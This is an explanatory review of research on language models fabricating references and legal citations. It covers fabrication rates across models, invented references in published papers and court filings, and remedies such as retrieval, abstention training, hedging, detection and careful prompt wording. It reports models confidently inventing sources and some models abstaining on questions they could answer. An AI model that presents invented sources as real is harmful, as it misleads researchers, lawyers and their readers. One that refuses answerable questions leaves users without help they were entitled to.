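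The clearest interaction appeared when the prompt asked for a literature survey with eight references in three or four groups. Claude Sonnet's share of real references rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while Qwen's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Because the effects go in opposite directions, no choice of measure can remove this interaction. Plausibly, a broad request lets a model that has memorized many papers cite the ones it has memorized best, while a model that has memorized few runs out and invents the rest. But the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much each had memorized.

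All these shares are probably a little too low. The search left 36–61% of the references unresolved, depending on the model and the request. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they couldn't determine the status of the other 15.

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a set of questions in nine languages about the content of language-processing papers, reports that question type tended to explain hallucination rates better than a paper's citation count did. This is some evidence that framing can matter more than coverage within a single field. But a citation count measures coverage of the paper as a whole, and the training data may cover the detail in a question much less well.

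### Familiar and less familiar disorders

An experiment on mental health research comes closer to a full test because it reports every combination of subject and request. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025. The subjects ranged from major depression, which is heavily studied, to binge eating disorder and the less well-known body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, the model wrote one general overview and one specialized review of digital treatments such as apps. The researchers searched for all 176 references by hand.

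| Disorder | Fabricated in the general review | Fabricated in the specialized review | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | +6 points | 3.2 |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | +29 points | 2.8 |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | −9 points | 0.7 |

The first two rows show the same conflict as the invented example. Specialization added almost five times as many percentage points for binge eating as for depression, but it multiplied the rate by slightly less for binge eating. Many statistical models compare the odds, which are the number of fabricated references divided by the number of real ones. Specialization multiplied the odds by 3.4 for depression and 4.2 for binge eating, a slight interaction on this measure.

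The counts are too small to choose between these verdicts. One more fabricated reference in the general review of depression would have halved its ratio. Even the 23-point gap between the first two rows has a rough 95% confidence interval of −3 to 49. The real uncertainty is larger, because each cell comes from a single response and the references within a response aren't independent.

Linardon and colleagues found that specialization made a statistically significant difference only for binge eating, and they did not formally test for an interaction. A significant effect for one disorder but not another is weak evidence that the effects differ, since the nonsignificant result may only reflect a smaller sample or a lower base rate.

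The last row doesn't fit the expected pattern. Only a handful of trials have tested digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, so the specialized review should have been the hardest of the six. The model may have stopped listing papers when it ran out. It gave only 17 references although the prompt asked for at least 20, and it met that minimum in the other five reviews. Chance would explain the result equally well.

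The effect of the disorder is better established. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. A specialized request again changes which papers the user wants, but its effect on coverage varies by disorder. The researchers count more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating.

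### Obscure courts and false premises

Legal questions also vary in both coverage and framing. Textbooks, news reports and thousands of later decisions discuss a famous Supreme Court ruling, while a trial court's ruling may appear only in a legal database. A user might also ask a question with a false premise, such as why a judge dissented when that judge joined the majority. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of legal hallucination in models that are now several generations old.

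An ordinary request from a lawyer often combines poor coverage with risky framing. A lawyer who asks for a decision by a particular state's courts that supports a particular argument assumes that one exists. Each condition also reduces the number of documents that mention a suitable case, possibly to zero. A lawyer can't easily switch to a better-known subject, as a student writing an essay might, because the facts and jurisdiction of the client's case are fixed.

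Legal citations also follow a strict format, with the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model can satisfy this format without having learned any matching case, as with the date range in the experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian.

### Invented references in published papers

Experiments measure what models generate, but users can check a reference before they publish it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to estimate how many invented references still end up in papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

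The researchers searched for each title in large databases of publications and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because the title is garbled or the source is obscure. The share of references that failed was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This gave them a total for each archive without having to decide whether any single reference was fake.

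In August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The estimate holds only if nothing except AI raised the share of unmatched titles after 2022. It leaves out real titles cited with false details, and real papers that don't support the claim they're cited for.

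These percentages are far below the rates in experiments because their denominators include all the references that people found without AI, and because they leave out invented references that authors noticed and deleted. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's list without checking every item. The paper also found more hallucinated references in manuscripts whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use.

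Computer science had one of the higher rates of hallucinated references among published papers, although Naser found the fewest in the field of AI. The two results are compatible because the number of false references depends on how often people ask a model for references as well as how often it fails. Computer scientists appear to use language models for writing more than most other researchers, so even a low failure rate per request can produce many false references.

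Real researchers named in invented references had, on average, 69% more publications than the researchers in comparable real references. This is consistent with the effects of training data coverage on names, since a model can easily produce a prominent author's name whether or not the cited paper exists.

Existing checks stopped only a minority of the hallucinated references. Submissions that arXiv moderators rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of accepted submissions, but the team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references still passed moderation. In a sample of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after publication.

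AI errors also reach the courts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report in which a leading law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. The blogger Pascal Hetzscholdt wrote in October 2026, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, that courts had imposed sanctions over AI errors in more than 2,000 cases. This figure is secondhand, and it can't show whether the risk per filing is rising, because a running total never falls and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

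### The newest models

Models fabricate references much less often than they did in the first tests. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate references, although some still do.

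This was one of 50 published findings that Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classify a finding as expired if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A finding of 55% fabrication would therefore expire if the trend fell to 11% or lower, though individual models could still have much higher rates. The findings on invented package names and on hallucinations in niche subjects have weakened but not expired.

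*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much less favorable result. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

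The difference probably comes largely from the requests. The 42 topics from 2023 were broad and meant for first-year students, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the economic effects of Brexit, and the models could choose any papers they knew. Filling a gap in a biomedical passage requires a paper that supports one specific statement. The models also differ. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, none released after May 2026 and some very small. Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its responses and gave no reference that the researchers could verify.

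Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of requests. When it did give a reference, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 is therefore safer than Sonnet 4.5 per request, but not per reference given. Only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of requests.

Even when a model identified a real paper, it often got the author list wrong. Among references with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had made up the others, probably because most texts cite a paper by its first author followed by "et al.", so the remaining names appear much less often. A single reference can therefore include both well covered and poorly covered facts,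 and a prompt that requires every field pushes the model to supply both.

Other specialist fields remain difficult. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested requests about neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. It found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's matched no real publication.

Newer models aren't always better. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser threshold, Haiku's increase shrinks from 8 points to less than 4.

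The overall decline fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that invented references were not statistically inevitable, because real publications appear in many places. Better recall and more frequent abstention can both lower the rate of invented references for well-known papers.

### Why false references keep appearing

Rates can fall while new cases keep appearing, partly because papers are published long after they are written. The counts from the four archives stop in August 2025, so they reflect models from 2025 and earlier, not those of late 2026.

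Research on the models has a similar delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the evaluation appeared online. A newly published hallucination rate is often a poor guide to the newest models. It may still describe what some people use, because companies keep older and cheaper models in their products.

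The total number of false references in print also depends on how much people use the models and how carefully they check the results. Suppose authors request 10 million references in one year, 20% are invented, and the authors catch nine in ten of these. That leaves 200,000 in print. Two years later, they request 60 million references from a better model that invents only 5%, but because they trust it more, they catch only eight in ten. That leaves 600,000 in print, three times as many as before, even though the model's rate of invention has fallen by three quarters.

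These numbers are invented, but AI use has in fact grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, though not all of that assistance involved references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that hallucinated references rose most steeply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest the delay reflects the arrival of tools that search for sources and add citations automatically.

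False references can also outlast the models that generated them. The same team found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but are cited in other papers. An author who looks up such a reference may find its entry and conclude that the paper exists.

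## What lowers the risk, from the data side and the user's side

A student who asks for papers on timber joints gets an invented one only if the model has no suitable paper to recall, it answers anyway, and nobody catches the error. Developers and users can intervene at each point. Most remedies have drawbacks, and often the model stops giving some correct answers.

### Putting missing facts into the training data

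Developers can add documents that state rare facts, or rewrite the few existing ones in many wordings. In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, paraphrases helped only with questions that presented the information in the same order as the training sentences. Rewritten documents therefore need to mention the beekeepers' society before its founder in some sentences and after him in others.

Those experiments used a small set of facts, so they can't show how many rewordings a model needs to learn a fact that is mixed in with trillions of other tokens. According to Badhe and colleagues, later training on common text can overwrite the small adjustments a model makes when it learns a rare fact, and rare names are harder to learn because models split them into many short tokens. Adding new facts in post-training is also risky, since Gekhman and colleagues found that it made a model worse at facts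 it had already learned.

Rewriting also can't supply a fact that nobody has digitized. If the only record of the society's founding date is a newsletter in a drawer, 30 rewrites of its web page won't contain the date, and the model writing them might make up a year.

### Search, and what happens when it finds nothing

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The facts needed for the answer don't have to be in the training data, but they have to be in the collection, the search has to find them, and the model has to use them correctly.

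Suppose an index contains the answers to 60% of questions about small societies, and the search finds 70% of those answers. The model then receives the answer to 42% of the questions. For the other 58%, it has to detect that the retrieved documents don't contain the answer.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this last step on US case law. Each of 5,314 items contains a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the earlier case's holding, meaning what it decided, from a list of five. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every item also has a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies.

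When the correct holding was missing, six general-purpose language models still chose one of the others 38–86% of the time. If a model did the same in the example of the small societies, it would answer 22–50% of all questions wrongly. Demir ran the models at low reasoning settings and let them reply only with the letter of an option, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of generating text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no correct one. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that did have a correct holding, while every general-purpose model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious general-purpose model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices when the correct holding was missing and at least 660 more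 unnecessary abstentions. That is about five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided, not counting wrong choices when the correct holding was listed. A lawyer who could face sanctions for a wrong citation might accept the extra lookups.

### Legal research tools

Some companies advertised their retrieval-based legal research tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) gave more than 200 legal questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included something false or cited a source that didn't support its claims. The three tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, for example by refusing or citing no source.

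One of the tools applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search based on similar wording can easily return an overruled decision, because the decision's text doesn't change. Magesh and colleagues also point out that a model may have seen a general rule so often in training that it follows it even when the retrieved text contains an exception. Uneven coverage can therefore cause errors even when the search succeeds. The framing of a question can too. Another tool failed to correct a question with a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage, and added more false information.

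LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions of the tools, so its 17–33% figure may not apply to the current ones. The tools can still cause trouble if lawyers don't check their output. Demir cites an October 2026 case in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

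Checking that a source exists would catch only some of these errors. Demir cites a public list of AI hallucinations in which 933 of 2,203 court matters involved a real source that didn't support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should check whether a source has the authority to support a claim, because a dissenting opinion, for example, can be real, relevant and correctly quoted without being the law.

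### Obscure subjects and languages with little text

Web search seems to help most when the subject of a question doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often abstained on invented names when they could search, probably because the search found nothing. They didn't measure this effect, and they expect search to help less with rare real subjects. A search for the beekeepers' society may find a few pages that mention it without its founding date, or pages about a society with a similar name. The model may then use those pages to build an answer even though they don't contain the date.

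For languages with little online text, Jung and Gonen expect the opposite error. A search in Icelandic might find too few pages about a real village society, and the model might wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. They didn't measure this either. In fields such as health and national security, privacy or security rules may prevent a model from searching at all.

A model can be far too confident even with retrieved documents. In *CalibraRL* (2026), a model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, and many of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%. It also responded "I don't know" to some questions that it answered correctly in other attempts.

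### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that penalizes wrong answers, and it can also serve as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method that gives developers finer control over how confident a model must be to answer, and reports that it largely preserves the model's other abilities. *CalibraRL* also adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how well the model answers the same question in other attempts, so that the model doesn't learn to withhold answers it can give.

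Any such method works only as well as the model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call this ability discrimination and distinguish it from calibration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

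A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and they simulate how values in this range affect abstention.

Suppose a model gets 750 out of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the wrong answers to 50 would also mean withholding 390 of the correct ones (52%). At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at about 0.95, a higher AUROC than they found for any method on such questions.

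Real models can do better than the simulation suggests. With Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two thirds of its wrong answers and lost only 14% of its correct ones. However, the target was less strict than in the simulation, and the model had to answer each question twice.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

To avoid losing these correct answers, Yona and colleagues suggest that a model could answer even when it is uncertain and say how uncertain it is. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. If it hedges instead, the user gets the 60 correct answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty, because the wording matches how likely the model is to give the same answer again. They count only confident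 errors as hallucinations.

Their definition makes sense for someone who reads the hedge and can check the answer. But it can lower the hallucination count without making any answer more accurate. If a model replies "possibly 1923" and the user copies only the year into a leaflet, the leaflet's readers get a false date with no hedge. The same happens when the answer goes into a form that accepts only a year.

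Faithful hedging also misses errors that a model is consistently confident about. It is hard to train, because fixed example answers go out of date as the model learns. "I'm not sure" may be the right answer early in training but wrong once the model has learned the fact. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a name is rare, so it would hedge on the beekeepers' founding date whether it had learned the date or invented it.

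Yona and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate of a model's own uncertainty becomes more useful when the model can search, because the model needs it to decide when to search and whether to rely on the results. They cite several studies in which search systems ran more searches than necessary.

### Warning signs in the data and inside the model

If thin coverage causes hallucinations, rare wording in a question might predict them. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two RedPajama models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question and answer appeared in the models' public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens.

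The counts were weak predictors. For questions without an accompanying text, the counts for the question's wording had an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer did better. One reason the counts did poorly is that ordinary questions contain many new phrases. In one question set, 44% of the five-token sequences appeared nowhere in the corpus. The counts also measure only how familiar the wording is, and a model may have learned the fact from a text that words it differently.

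Adding the counts to the model's own probabilities raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on another. The second gain is less impressive than it looks. Part of it came from answers that consisted only of "Q:", a fragment of the prompt's format, which a user could spot without counts, and a simple cutoff on the model's probabilities also reached 64.2% on that set. The training data of most commercial models is secret, so outsiders can't count phrases in it.

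Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, look inside the model instead. They adapt methods that image classifiers use to recognize objects unlike any in their training data. A language model chooses each token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers, *w*, for every token in its vocabulary, and giving each token a score. One of their measures estimates how far the state is from the point where another token would win:

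distance ≈ (score of the top token − score of the other token) ÷ ‖*w*top − *w*other‖

The method adjusts this distance for the size of the state, then averages it over many alternative tokens and over the whole answer. A small average means a slight change could have led to a different answer, which suggests the model was unsure.

On commonsense and mathematics questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.69–0.78, compared with 0.62–0.73 for a standard measure based on token probabilities. It slowed the model by only about 2%. But its advantage can shrink when the answer to a factual question is only a few tokens long, such as a founding year. It also needs access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

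Naser trained a classifier to recognize invented references from details in their text, such as the number of authors, which tends to be lower in invented ones. On references from models left out of its training, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.83. It could help sort a long list, but looking up each title is more reliable.

### Agreement as a filter

Invented details tend to vary from one attempt to the next, while a well-learned fact stays the same. In Naser's audit of references, 16.5% of the titles that only one of the ten models gave were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repeating a request to the same model helped too. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

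These figures probably make agreement look more useful than it is. Many of Naser's requests came with a list of candidate papers, and models that copy from the same list will agree on real titles. Naser doesn't report excluding these requests. A real title missing its subtitle might also count as a separate title that only one model gave, and then fail the database check.

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. If two models each invent a paper title at random from 1,000 plausible ones, they will match on average once in 1,000 attempts. But if a nonexistent paper has spread through reference lists on the web, both models may have learned it. If each gives it half the time, they will agree on it in about a quarter of cases. The same can happen with a popular misconception or the standard answer to a familiar puzzle.

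Models from the same developer are especially likely to share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a paper is real than agreement between models from different developers. Naser measured overlap as the number of titles both models gave, divided by the number of different titles they gave in total. It was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, compared with 0.15–0.25 for most pairs. Some of this overlap arises because both models gave mostly real, famous papers.

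A second model's opinion is more useful when that model tends to make different mistakes from the first. In one of Demir's legal items, the correct holding was not among the options. All six general-purpose models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models chose "none of these". Across the test, accepting the best general-purpose model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more items to a person for review.

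Requiring models to agree also filters out good answers about obscure subjects. A real conference paper on timber joints may appear in only one of ten models' answers, so the filter would reject it along with the fabricated ones. The filter works best for classic works, which were already the least likely to be fabricated.

### Wording that researchers have tested

The PhantomBench results suggest that asking whether something exists is safer than asking what it means. But Jung and Gonen asked these questions separately, so they didn't test whether asking about existence first improves the answer to a second question. If the first answer is no, the user can still stop or look for another source. A "no" doesn't prove that the thing doesn't exist, though, because models treat rare real things much like invented ones.

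Permission to say "I don't know" has been part of prompting advice for years, and its effect varies greatly between models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this permission with a more detailed prompt on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known subjects. The detailed prompt asks the model for its confidence and states that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

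| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| | Detailed prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| | Detailed prompt | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
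| | Detailed prompt | 22 | 23 | 55 |

Simple permission worked as well as the detailed prompt for Gemini, but it led Llama to avoid nearly every question. With it, GPT-5 mini lost half of its correct answers but almost 90% of its wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two prompts are about equally useful for GPT-5 mini. If wrong answers do more harm than that, simple permission is better.

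Asking the model for its confidence prevented some of the unnecessary abstentions. Without that part of the detailed prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%. The points worked more like a general hint to be careful than like a rule. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini behaved almost as it did with a penalty of 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, it should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right.

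Evidence strongly supports supplying the facts when the prompt contains everything needed to answer the question, as the profiles of scientists did in Hu and colleagues' test. The question should still be neutral, because Kim and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion can mislead a model even when the prompt contains those facts. Background details do not replace a source. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, although the prompt described the relevant symptoms and signs.

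The advice to stop demanding a fixed number of items is plausible but untested in these experiments, because Naser always asked for at least eight papers when the models had to recall them. The two GPT-5 models gave fewer than half as many references as most of the others and had the lowest hallucination rates under the stricter threshold. That fits the idea that models invent references when they run out of real ones, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

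### One request, worded two ways

Suppose the engineering student asks: "List eight recent papers proving that post-tensioned timber joints survive earthquakes. Give all the authors, the journal and the year. Just the list, please."

This request is for papers that the training data barely covers. Its wording implies that at least eight exist and suggests what they should conclude. It also requires details that a model may not have learned, such as every co-author's name, and doesn't give the model the option of reporting that it found only two papers.

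The student could instead search a publication database, paste the records and abstracts into the prompt, and ask: "Do any of these papers report earthquake tests of post-tensioned timber joints? List the ones that do, and quote the sentence that shows it. If there are none, say so. Copy the authors from the records, and leave any missing details blank."

| Change | Step it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
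| Pasting in the records | The model can read the details and doesn't have to recall them | Tested with profiles of scientists; Naser gives no separate result for supplied lists of papers |
| "Do any" replaces "proving" | The question no longer presupposes an answer or suggests one | Tested with invented names and with leading questions |
| "If there are none, say so" | The model has an acceptable way to abstain | Tested on short factual questions, with large differences between models |
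| Blank fields allowed | The format no longer forces an invention | Tested in forms, where required fields with no "unknown" option led to fabrication |
| No fixed number | The model has less reason to pad the list | Untested |
| Quoting a sentence | The student can catch an unsupported claim by checking the abstract | Untested |

The second request takes more work, and its result depends on the student's search. If the database lists a relevant paper under "prestressed wood connections", the search may miss it, and the model may correctly reply that none of the records qualify. The student should then try other search terms before concluding that nobody has tested such joints.
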